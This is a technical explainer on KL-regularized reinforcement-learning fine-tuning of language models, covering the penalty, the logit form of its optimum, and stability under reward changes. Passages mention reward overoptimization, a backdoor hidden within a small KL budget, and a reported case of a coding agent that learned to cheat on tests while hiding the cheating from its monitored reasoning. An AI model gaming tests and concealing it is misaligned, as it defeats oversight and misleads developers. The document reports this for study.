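# KL-regularized fine-tuning: how much behavioral stability it buys and what it costs in fidelity to the reward

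## The penalty, and what stability and fidelity mean here

KL-regularized fine-tuning trains language models by reinforcement learning. The training objective rewards responses that score well and subtracts a penalty when the model's behavior moves away from that of an earlier model, usually the one this training started from. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers use the method to build chatbots and coding agents, after the model has learned to predict text. Lambert (2026) estimates in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that reinforcement learning now uses more computing than the initial training on text.

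A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a *policy*, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) treated the language model as one in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The prompt is the situation, the response is the action, and training moves probability from some responses to others. The *reference model*, π_ref, is a second policy that stays frozen during training. It is usually the model from before reinforcement learning began, but Lambert notes in *Regularization*, a textbook chapter on the penalty, that it can also be an earlier checkpoint from the reinforcement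 learning itself.

### Where the reward comes from

The reward r(x, y) is a number assigned to each response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), this number comes from a model trained on human judgments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, asked paid labelers which summary in each pair was better, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the labelers' choices. They then trained the summarizing policy to raise the reward model's score. The reward model is needed because having people judge every training response would cost too much. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policy for two million episodes but had at most 60,000 human labels.

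Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks a mathematical answer against the known one or runs the tests that a piece of code must pass. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the method under that name, kept the rest of the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty.

In both cases the score that training optimizes is a *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is what the designers want, such as a summary that a reader finds faithful or code that does its job. A reward model fitted to a limited set of comparisons will score some responses wrongly, and a test suite can be just as inaccurate. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated more than 13,000 command-line tasks with automatic tests for training agents, then had a language model review the tests. The reviewer marked 76.4% of the tasks as having tests too weak to enforce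 a correct solution, and the team had to repair them before training. An agent that passes a weak test gets the full proxy reward but may get no true reward.

Nobody can observe the true reward at scale, so some experiments use a stand-in. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the "gold" scores of one large reward model as the true reward and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. This let them track both proxy and gold scores during training. *Overoptimization* is the part of training where the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

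### The objective, with numbers

Training maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The penalty strength β sets the price of a unit of divergence. For a single prompt,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

which is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much likelier the new policy makes each response than the reference did. No program can sum over every possible text, and none needs to. It samples a response, computes the log-probability under both models and subtracts. Ziegler and colleagues simply folded the result into the reward, so that each response earned r − β · log(π/π_ref). A response that the policy has made ten times likelier than the reference did therefore costs 2.3β every time it comes up.

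Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.9 has a divergence of

0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Expected reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.9. At β = 0.5 the penalty is 0.184 and the objective comes to 0.716, comfortably above the 0.5 that the reference itself would score. At β = 2 the penalty is 0.736, the objective drops to 0.164, and a move this large is worse than no move.

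If the reference instead gives A a probability of only 0.01, raising it to 0.9 gives a KL divergence of 3.82 nats, about ten times as much as in the even case, because the penalty is largest for probability placed where the reference had almost none. The order of the two distributions also matters. In the even case, the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is 0.511 rather than 0.368. A value of β means little without the scale of the reward, since doubling both β and every reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

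### What the penalty was for

One of Ziegler and colleagues' two main worries was fluency. They trained a model to write continuations that a sentiment classifier would score as positive, and without the penalty it produced strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" because the classifier measured only sentiment. They later asked human labelers to judge only style and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the penalty was in effect part of the task definition.

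The other worry was the reward model's accuracy. A reward model learns from samples that particular models produced, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations. Stiennon and colleagues also used the penalty for this reason, to keep the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. They added that the penalty acts as an entropy bonus, which encourages a spread of responses instead of collapse onto a single one.

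A model can write fluently and still produce bad text, as Ziegler's team learned by accident. A bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL term. The resulting model wrote natural language but optimized for negative sentiment. It answered every prompt, however innocent, with sexually explicit text, which labelers had been told to rate lowest.

### Three things called stability

Claims that the penalty makes fine-tuning "stable" run together properties that have little to do with one another.

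*Reward stability* means that a small change in the reward produces only a small change in the trained policy. Suppose A and B from the earlier example have equal reference probability and nearly equal rewards, 1.00 and 0.99. Without a penalty, the best policy always answers A. If the developers retrain the reward model on slightly different data and the two scores swap, the best policy always answers B. With a penalty, the best policy weights each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), so at β = 0.1 the same swap moves A's share only from 0.525 to 0.475.

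*Retention* means that behavior training was not meant to change stays the same. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning in stages, first for reasoning, then for agent tasks, then for general conversation. The report warns that such a sequence can erode skills from earlier stages, so the developers added a last stage that used the earlier checkpoints as teachers to recover them. At β = 0, the objective makes no reference to the starting model, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so nothing in it protects old skills.

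*Run stability* means that the training run does not diverge or collapse. *ReToolSQL* (2026) reports an example from training a small model to write database queries. With no penalty, the policy's entropy (how widely it spreads its choices) fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in the first 40 steps, and accuracy then stopped improving. A small penalty early in training slowed the fall, and accuracy kept rising well past that point. Runs can also collapse for reasons unrelated to the reference model. During GLM-5's training, performance dropped drastically within a few steps and entropy fell sharply because one numerical operation in the network did not return the same result each time. The developers fixed this by changing the operation.

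### Two things called fidelity

*Proxy fidelity* is how close the policy comes to the highest proxy reward available. Ziegler and colleagues could measure part of this in their sentiment experiment because they knew the reward function and could estimate the best reward attainable at a given divergence. After two million training episodes, their policy was still well short of that reward, and longer training closed most of the gap. A policy can therefore fall short of the highest proxy reward because the penalty restricts it or because it has not been trained for long enough, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

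*True fidelity* is how much true reward the policy earns. Stiennon and colleagues trained a summarizer hard against an early reward model, and it summarized a complaint about a broken fridge as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", followed by swearing and a plea for help. Light optimization had improved the summaries, according to labelers, but heavy optimization reduced true fidelity, and the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

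In that experiment, weakening the penalty past a certain point raised proxy fidelity but lowered true fidelity. Run stability and proxy fidelity can conflict as well. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10*, a companion to the textbook, that in the Tmax work a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and that the team settled on β = 0. An extremely large β leaves the reference model unchanged, so the model learns nothing even though its reward stability and retention are perfect.

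A small KL divergence does not prove that a policy has retained the reference's behavior. Gao and colleagues caution that a tiny but well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially within a small KL budget. For example, suppose a policy changes on only one prompt in a thousand, where it now always gives a response that the reference gave 1% of the time. The divergence on that prompt is log 100, or 4.6 nats, so the average over all prompts is 0.0046 nats. Ziegler and colleagues set targets of 6 and 10 nats for their style tasks, so a backdoor of this sort would not show on the training curve.

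### Penalty, update limit and temperature

Two other controls look like the reference penalty and do different work.

One is a limit on the size of each update. Most of the algorithms in use descend from proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO collects responses from the current policy, then improves the policy on that batch. For each token it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and it clips the objective so that pushing the ratio beyond a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, brings no further gain. Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty toward the previous policy. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, training averaged −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, 0.82 with clipping, and 0.74 with the best version of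 the KL penalty.

Such limits mainly serve run stability. They slow the policy's movement but don't tie it to any fixed point. A token whose probability starts at 0.10 and grows by a fifth at every update reaches 0.62 after ten updates, though no single update exceeds the limit. Gao and colleagues observe that PPO's limit also makes divergence from the initial policy grow much more slowly, even with the reference penalty set to zero, so a run at β = 0 is rarely unrestrained.

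The notation adds to the confusion because β means different things in different papers. Schulman and colleagues use β for the penalty toward the previous policy. The GLM-5 report drops the reference penalty and uses β = 2 to bound the mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them.

*Sampling temperature*, T, applies when the finished model generates text. The program divides the model's raw scores for the next token by T before turning them into probabilities. If A and B are single tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, then T = 0.5 changes these to 0.988 and 0.012, T = 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25, and T = 0 always picks A. This step doesn't use the reward, so a low temperature amplifies whatever the policy already favors, including mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues used T = 0 for their final human evaluations because it did better than higher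 settings. Ziegler and colleagues instead built a temperature below 1 into their model before reinforcement learning started, which changed the reference.

### Practice in 2026

The penalty remains standard with learned reward models, and Lambert's chapter describes it as part of most RLHF implementations. With verifiable rewards, it is often small or absent. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) still presents the KL term as a common addition to RLVR, while *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets β = 0 and cites recent work in support. GLM-5's developers removed the term from their reasoning training to speed up improvement. When the term is kept, β is usually low. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) treats β = 0.04 as typical and β = 1 as a stress test.

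Lambert gives two reasons for the shift. The first is that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models are. The second is that in long agent tasks, with dozens of tool calls and separate software for generation and training, the failure that stops a run is drift between the policy being trained and the copy that produced its samples. Update limits address this drift, and recent work has focused on them. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces PPO's ratio with an estimate of how much probability has moved. A rare token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0005 has a ratio of 5, far outside the clipping range, even though its probability has changed by only 0.0004.

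## Why the best penalized policy is a logit choice rule

For a single prompt, the policy that earns the most reward net of the KL penalty is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Economists have used nearly the same formula since the 1950s, under the name *logit*, to describe how people choose among options with different payoffs. Their results carry over to fine-tuned models where the assumptions behind them do, and some of those assumptions fail.

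### The proof

Prompts don't interact in the objective, so if the policy is free to assign any probabilities, the maximization can proceed one prompt at a time. For one prompt the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ_y π(y) · log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The reward r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β). Writing it this way puts both terms under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ_y π(y) · log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

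By the definition of π*, the denominator inside the logarithm is Z · π*(y). Z is the same for every y, so it comes out of the sum:

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. (Since log u ≤ u − 1, the sum of π · log(π*/π) is at most the sum of π* − π, which is zero.) J therefore reaches its maximum only at π = π*, where it equals β · log Z. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents, where y is everything that happens in an episode.

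Suppose the reference policy gives response A a probability of 0.8 and response B a probability of 0.2, and the rewards are 1.0 for A and 1.2 for B. Under the best penalized policy, the odds of B against A are (0.2/0.8) · exp(0.2/β).

| β | exp(0.2/β) | Odds of B against A | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 7.39 | 1.85 | 0.65 |
| 0.02 | 22,026 | 5,507 | 0.9998 |

At β = 1, the better response, B, is only three percentage points more likely than under the reference policy. The two responses are equally likely at β ≈ 0.144, and B quickly becomes much more likely as β falls further.

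At the optimum, every response has the same reward after subtracting its penalty. At β = 0.1, this value is 1.0 − 0.1 · log(0.351/0.8) = 1.082 for A and 1.2 − 0.1 · log(0.649/0.2) = 1.082 for B. If one value were higher, shifting probability toward that response would raise the objective. Rearranging this condition expresses the reward in terms of the policy, as r(y) = β · log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β · log Z. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this formula to train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The unknown Z cancels because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt.

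Two responses with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, checked this on a toy problem with 100 actions, of which two separate blocks of 25 earned a reward. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm kept probability on both blocks at every β above zero. A response with zero probability in the reference stays at zero, whatever its reward. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, similarly note that a method whose target is a reweighted frozen reference can preserve or reweight only what the reference already contains. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so in practice a response the reference disfavors is usually hard to reach rather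 than impossible. If a response is a million times less likely than another in the reference and its reward is higher by 1, the two become equally likely only when β falls to 0.072.

### The shortfall of every other policy

Subtracting J(π) from its maximum gives an exact identity:

J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The divergence here is measured to the optimum, whereas the penalty uses the divergence to the reference. In the example at β = 0.1, the best attainable value is 1.0823. A policy that always answers B gets the highest reward but incurs a penalty of 0.1 · log 5, which leaves 1.0391. The untouched reference scores 1.04, so under this objective always giving the better response is slightly worse than not training at all.

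Because the identity averages over π's own responses, a policy can omit some of the responses π* would give and have only a small shortfall. If it drops a set of responses with total probability 0.1 under π* and scales up the rest in proportion, the shortfall is −β · log 0.9, or about 0.01 at β = 0.1. A training run can therefore come close to the optimal objective value while missing responses that make up a tenth of π*'s probability.

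*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) uses the identity to study what happens when developers must estimate the reward from human comparisons. Earlier theory bounds the resulting policy's shortfall at a rate proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. Kang proves that a different error, the reward lost by taking the response the fitted reward ranks highest, shrinks exponentially in n. The proof assumes a fixed minimum gap between the best response and the rest, which near-synonymous answers would violate. Where the assumption holds, a reward model can identify the best response with far fewer comparisons than the policy built on it needs to get the probabilities right.

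### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). The reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood of some evidence, and π* is the posterior. In their appendix, they set β = 1 and assume that rewards are never positive, so that exp(r(y)) can serve as the probability that response y passes a test, such as one for offensive language. The best policy is then the reference's distribution over responses, conditional on passing the test.

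Rewards that have a maximum can always be shifted to be zero or less, because subtracting a constant from all of them leaves π* unchanged. In the example, subtracting 1.2 gives B a reward of 0 and A a reward of −0.2. At β = 0.1, B always passes and A passes with probability exp(−2) = 0.135. Of 1,000 responses drawn from the reference, 200 are B and all of them pass, while 800 are A and about 108 pass. B makes up 200 of the 308 that pass, or 65%, as in the table. Sampling from the reference and discarding failures therefore produces the best policy without any training, although it requires too many samples to be practical when few responses pass.

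Setting β below 1 amounts to counting the same evidence several times. A passes a single test with probability exp(−0.2) = 0.819 and ten such tests in a row with probability exp(−2) = 0.135. If the reward is wrong, this repetition concentrates the posterior without making it more accurate.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that the penalty does more than compensate for bad reward models. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response even if the reward is perfect, which they consider undesirable in a model meant to produce varied text. They also conclude that choosing a target distribution and reaching it are separate problems that can fail separately. They argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning, partly because related methods that minimize a different divergence work about as well. This objection concerns the framing, and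 the optimum is the same on either view. They concede that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on settings such as β.

### Four origins of the logit rule

The logit rule gives option i, with payoff v_i, the probability

P(i) = exp(λ · v_i) / Σ_j exp(λ · v_j)

where λ is the precision of choice. At λ = 0 every option is equally likely, and as λ grows the best option takes over. This is π* with λ = 1/β and a uniform reference. With a uniform reference, the example at β = 0.1 would give B a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.65. No developer would want a uniform reference over text, since most strings of tokens are gibberish. But π* is still a logit rule if the log of the reference probability counts as part of the payoff, and *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) interprets a formula with prior weights in the same way.

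In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published the oldest derivation of the rule for more than two options. Luce assumed that the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on which other options are available, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). The logit formula follows if each option's payoff is defined as the log of the ratio between its probability and that of an arbitrary baseline option. Because these ratios are the same in every set of options, the payoffs determine the probabilities in every set. The derivation describes a logit chooser's behavior but doesn't explain it. It also can't distinguish a response that is likely because the reference favors it from one that is likely because its reward is high.

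A second derivation, associated with the economist Daniel McFadden, starts from *random utility*. Each option has a payoff v_i plus a random term, and the person picks the option with the highest total. The logit rule with λ = 1 results when the random terms are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below e is exp(−exp(−e)). If t = exp(−e), where e is option i's draw, the probability that option i is chosen is the integral of exp(−t · Σ_j exp(v_j − v_i)) over t from zero to infinity. This equals 1/Σ_j exp(v_j − v_i), which is the logit formula. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the model with dinner recipes. Each recipe has a base appeal, individual diners add their own tastes, and the logit probabilities describe the population of diners.

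*Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (Mattsson and Weibull 2000; journal version 2002) derives the logit rule from *control costs*. The decision maker knows which outcome is best but must make an effort to avoid mistakes in carrying out the choice, and the cost of that effort is subtracted from the payoff. One cost function, characterized by axioms, yields the logit rule, and the model provides a foundation for the quantal response models of game theory. In a random-utility model, a person with two identical options does better on average than a person with one, because the larger of two random draws tends to exceed a single draw. Mattsson and Weibull remove this advantage by normalizing for the number of options. Duplicate options don't raise the value of the penalized objective either, since Z is an average of exp(r/β) under the reference and doesn't grow with their number.

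The fourth origin is *rational inattention*, in which the decision maker doesn't know the payoffs and can learn about them only by giving up some payoff. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), make this loss proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured by entropy. Their λ is the constant of proportionality, so it corresponds to β and not to precision. They prove that when the true payoffs are v, the decision maker chooses option i with probability proportional to P⁰_i · exp(v_i/λ). The weight P⁰_i is the probability of choosing i averaged over the payoffs that the decision maker considered possible beforehand. If the options looked alike beforehand, the weights are equal and the rule reduces to ordinary logit.

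### Which origin fits fine-tuning

Rational inattention seems to match best, because its formula has prior weights P⁰ where π* has the reference, but the person chooses these weights, and they shift when λ or the person's beliefs change. If the weights were fixed, the person would face exactly the fine-tuning problem, because the total information cost is λ times the average KL divergence between the person's choices, given the true payoffs, and P⁰. The person gives zero weight to any option that is worse than another in every possible case, and so would never choose A knowing that A pays 1.0 and B pays 1.2. The fine-tuned policy at β = 1 chooses A 77% of the time, because its reference is frozen.

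Random utility also fits poorly, because a reward model usually gives the same response the same score every time, so there is no hidden variation in taste to average over. The theory better suits an earlier step of RLHF, in which developers fit the reward model to labelers' choices with a logit formula, because labelers differ from one another and an individual labeler isn't always consistent.

In the remaining account, control costs, someone knows the payoffs but pays a cost for departing from a default way of behaving. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, built a general model of this trade-off, which reduces to maximizing expected utility when the costs are ignored. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) describes their cost as the KL divergence from a prior distribution,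 and the plain logit rule as a special case. This is the fine-tuning objective when the prior is the reference policy. The boundary with rational inattention isn't sharp. Costain and Nakov (2021), in *Control costs, rational inattention, and retail price dynamics*, use a control-cost model to approximate a rational-inattention one in a study of supermarket prices. The relevant difference for fine-tuning is whether the default is fixed.

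The analogy stops at the meaning of the parameter. Economists observe choices and infer how precise they are. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026), for instance, treats the unit cost of information as a quantity to estimate. An economist who knew the default probabilities and the payoffs in the example, and saw people choose B 65% of the time, would calculate

1/β = [log(0.65/0.35) − log(0.2/0.8)] / 0.2 ≈ 10

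Engineers choose β before training begins, but they can still use the calculation to check whether training reached its optimum. If a run at β = 0.1 ended with B at 40%, the result would be about 5 instead of 10, and the policy would be behaving as if the penalty were twice as strong. In a person, the leftover probability on A is an error or the result of limited attention, whereas in π* it is optimal under the designers' objective.

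Real runs may stop well short of π*. Nicolicioiu and colleagues acknowledge that many methods omit an explicit penalty, but they still consider the formula a reasonable model because training starts from the reference and rarely continues to convergence, so the policy stays close to it. The effective β then depends on when training stopped, so nobody chooses it directly.

### Only the ratio of reward to β matters

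The reward enters π* only as r/β, so the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward. Matějka and McKay derive the counterpart for people, showing that scaling up all payoffs has the same effect as lowering the cost of information, because higher stakes make it worthwhile to acquire more information.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. At β = 0.04, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(25), or about 72 billion. If a correct answer earned 0.1 instead, the same β would multiply the odds by about 12.

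Reward models are usually fitted to pairwise comparisons on the assumption that labelers prefer B to A with odds of exp(r(B) − r(A)). Differences in reward are therefore log-odds, so a gap of 1 means that labelers prefer B 73% of the time and a gap of 0.2 means 55%. At β = 1, the best policy multiplies the reference's odds of B over A by the labelers' odds. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by the tenth power of the labelers' odds, so a 55% preference multiplies the reference's odds by 7.4. Developers who rescale the reward model's output lose this interpretation unless they rescale β by the same factor.

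Even the way an objective is written can hide the scale. Xu and colleagues multiply the expected reward by the number of comparisons in the dataset before subtracting the penalty, so with 60,000 comparisons, a coefficient of 6,000 in their formula corresponds to β = 0.1 here. Scaling can also vary between prompts. If an algorithm divides each prompt's rewards by their spread, a prompt whose responses all score nearly the same gets a much weaker effective penalty than one with widely spread scores.

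### Paraphrases count as separate options

Luce's property has an awkward consequence that the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960. Suppose a traveler is indifferent between a bus and a train and takes each half the time. If the company adds a second bus, identical except for its color, the logit rule gives each of the three vehicles a third of the trips, so the train loses riders even though the traveler has no meaningfully new option. Xu and colleagues give a text version with three guesses at a person's favorite pet, "dog", "cat" and "feline". Adding the synonym "feline" lowers the predicted share of dog lovers from a half to a third. The problem is pervasive in language because almost any response has near-equivalents.

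The problem can corrupt the reward before the penalty is applied. Xu and colleagues fitted reward models to choices among four answers, one from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and three from its successor, GPT-4. Even when a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's more informative answers, the fitted reward scored GPT-3.5's higher because the three similar answers split the vote. If 60% of people want the informative kind and choose among its three versions at random, each version gets 20% and the short answer gets 40%, so a logit fit gives the short answer twice the weight of each informative one. Ordinary pairwise comparisons mostly avoid this error.

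In the policy itself, the reference provides some protection. Suppose B has two wordings with the same reward, and the reference splits B's 0.2 evenly between them. At β = 0.1, their combined share is still 0.65. But if the second wording is given the same reference weight as B, and A and B keep their old ratio, A's share falls from 0.35 to 0.21. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* says that prior probabilities avoid the IIA property, but they do so only if the prior is adjusted for duplicates. A rationally inattentive person makes that adjustment automatically, and Matějka and McKay prove that such a person treats known duplicates as one option. A frozen reference doesn't adjust, so it helps only to the extent that it already divides probability sensibly among wordings.

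Unequal scores weaken the protection further. If B's two wordings earn 1.1 and 1.3, the average is still 1.2, but at β = 0.1 B's combined share rises from 0.65 to 0.74, and 88% of that share goes to the higher-scoring wording. The exponential weighting favors meanings whose wordings vary in score, so a meaning that can be phrased in many ways gains if the reward model scores some of the phrasings too generously. The penalty also applies to changes of wording that leave the meaning intact. A policy that moved all of B's original probability onto one of the two wordings would have a divergence of 0.2 · log 2, or 0.14 nats.

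### Sampling temperature is no substitute for β

In the plain logit rule, lowering the temperature and raising the precision are the same operation, which may be why people confuse sampling temperature with β. With a reference that isn't uniform, they differ. Sampling from π* at temperature T raises its probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them, which gives

π_T(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/T) · exp(r(y)/(βT))

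A temperature of T changes the reward term as if β had become βT, but it also changes the reference, sharpening it when T is below 1 and flattening it when T is above 1.

In the example at β = 1, B has a probability of 0.23. Halving β raises this to 0.27, but halving the temperature T instead lowers it to 0.09 because the policy still favors A. At T = 0, the model always answers A, the response with the lower reward. At β = 0.1, B has a probability of 0.65. Halving β raises this to 0.93, while halving the temperature raises it only to 0.77.

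The formula holds exactly when T acts on whole responses. Generation software applies T to one token at a time, which can give very different results. Suppose a model starts with "Yes" 40% of the time and "No" 60% of the time. After "Yes" it always continues the same way, and after "No" it continues in one of ten equally likely ways, so each complete "No" response has a probability of 6%. At T = 0.5, reweighting whole responses would raise the probability of "Yes" to 82%, because the most likely response starts with "Yes". Reweighting token by token lowers it to 31%, because "No" is the more likely first token.

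## How much a changed reward changes the policy

Developers rarely train twice on exactly the same reward. They refit reward models on new comparisons and fix tests that proved too weak, and each time some scores change. The effect on the best policy depends mostly on how large those changes are relative to β.

### Without a penalty, the best policy jumps

In the running example, response A earns 1.0 and response B earns 1.2, so without a penalty the best policy always answers B. Suppose a new reward model scores A 0.09 higher and B 0.09 lower. B still scores higher, 1.11 to 1.09, so the best policy doesn't change. If the shifts are 0.11 instead, A scores 1.11 and B scores 1.09, so the best policy always answers A. At exactly 0.10 the responses tie and every mixture of them is optimal, but any further change in the gap between them makes the best policy always choose one. In general, if the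 best response leads by a gap g and no score changes by more than ε, that response is guaranteed to stay best only while ε is below g/2.

In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) proves a version of this for sequences of decisions, where each token is an action and a discount factor γ < 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. If no reward changes by more than ε, the optimal value of any action changes by at most ε/(1−γ). The optimal choice of action varies continuously with the reward where the best action is unique, but it can jump where several actions tie. In the example, shifts of 0.15 against B lower the best attainable reward only from 1.2 to 1.15 but reverse the policy that attains it.

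Randomizing among the tied actions doesn't prevent abrupt changes in the policy. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over m tied actions must move (m−1)/m of that probability as soon as one action becomes slightly better than the others. To prove this, Xu adds a small bump to the value of one tied action and derives the reward that would produce the new values. That reward differs from the original by at most 1+γ times the height of the bump, so an arbitrarily small change in the reward can cause a jump of fixed size in the policy.

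Xu argues that ties are common in reasoning tasks because a check on the final answer gives every correct solution the same reward, whether the reasoning is short or long, sound or fabricated. A small extra term in the reward can then determine which of these solutions the model learns to produce. Developers can add such a term deliberately, as in one method Xu discusses, where the reward falls by 0.0003 for each token a response is over or under the requested length. Models trained this way learned to meet the requested length without losing accuracy.

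Xu also interprets some failures as jumps. In one example, OpenAI researchers penalized a coding agent for reasoning that revealed cheating on tests. The agent passed more tests honestly, but it also learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. Xu concedes that the size of this change to the reward is unknown. Penalizing an entire strategy may well be a large change, and a large change can alter the best policy even if no other policy was tied with it.

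### Xu's perturbation experiments

More direct evidence comes from Xu, who trained three versions of a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. The prompts fell into three classes (safety, human values and general), each with its own reward model. Models 1 and 2 used the same data in the same proportions and differed only in a slight change to the safety reward model. Model 3 used Model 1's reward models, but its training data omitted about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Xu reports large differences between Model 1 and each of the others on safety and human-value benchmarks outside the training distribution.

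These results are weak evidence for a cliff. Xu doesn't state how far the modified reward model's scores differed from the original's, so readers can't compare the change in behavior with the change in reward. Xu also reports no second run of Model 1 with a different random seed. Two runs on the same reward can produce different policies, and Xu names noise from sampling and gradient updates as a source of such variation. The comparison with Model 3 changes the data and not the reward models, so it is relevant to the theorem only if we assume that the data determine how the model weighs its three rewards.

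The experiments also don't test whether a penalty helps, because all three runs already had one. Xu lists a KL coefficient of 0.001. The training algorithm normalized rewards within each group of eight responses to the same prompt. If half the responses in a group score 1.00 and half score 0.99, normalizing by their spread turns the scores into roughly +1 and −1. A reward model that swapped the two scores would change each score by 0.01 and each normalized reward by about 2.

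### The penalty turns the cliff into a slope

The best penalized policy, in logarithms, is

log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

Raising the reward of some response y′ raises the middle term only if y is that same response. It also raises log Z, at a rate of π(y′)/β. Multiplying the resulting change in log π(y) by π(y) gives the derivative

∂π(y)/∂r(y′) = π(y) · (1[y = y′] − π(y′)) / β

where 1[y = y′] is 1 if the two responses are the same and 0 otherwise. A response therefore gains from its own reward at the rate π(y)(1 − π(y))/β, which is never more than 1/(4β). With any β above zero, the jump is gone.

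A response's probability is most sensitive to its reward when that probability is 50%. In the example, B reaches 50% when its lead in reward offsets the reference's four-to-one preference for A, at a lead of β · log 4. That lead is 0.139 at β = 0.1 and 0.028 at β = 0.02, so it approaches zero as the penalty weakens. The range of rewards over which the probability shifts also narrows. P(B) climbs from 10% to 90% as B's lead grows by 4.4β, which is 4.4 units of reward at β = 1 but only 0.088 at β = 0.02.

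The derivative alone can mislead because it describes only the effect of small reward changes. Lowering B's reward by 0.01 lowers P(B) by 0.002 at β = 1, by 0.023 at β = 0.1 and by 0.0001 at β = 0.02. The weakest penalty gives the most stable policy on this test, but only because P(B) is nearly flat as a function of reward at that point. A larger change in reward can still shift P(B) sharply.

### A bound for changes of any size

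Suppose no reward changes by more than ε. In the logarithmic formula, r(y)/β then changes by at most ε/β. So does log Z, because every term in Z gets multiplied by a factor between exp(−ε/β) and exp(ε/β). Together,

|log π′(y) − log π(y)| ≤ 2ε/β

where π′ is the best policy under the new reward. The reference term is the same before and after, so it cancels. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove the same result for the plain logit rule, as part of a model in which a person consults several AI systems and then chooses by quantal response. No choice probability changes by more than a factor of exp(2λε).

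Rare responses can become much more common even when the ratio is bounded. At β = 0.02 and ε = 0.15, a response's probability can grow by a factor of up to exp(15), or about 3.3 million. A response given once in a million times could become the policy's usual answer if its reward rose by 0.15 and all the others fell by 0.15. At β = 1, the same change could make it at most 35% more likely.

To measure how much probability moves in all, statisticians use the *total variation distance*, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of responses. Take a set with probability p. The change in reward can multiply the odds of an answer from this set by at most k = exp(2ε/β), so the new probability is at most kp/(1 − p + kp). The increase over p is largest when p = 1/(1 + √k), where it equals (√k − 1)/(√k + 1). Substituting for k gives

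TV(π, π′) ≤ tanh(ε/2β) ≤ ε/2β

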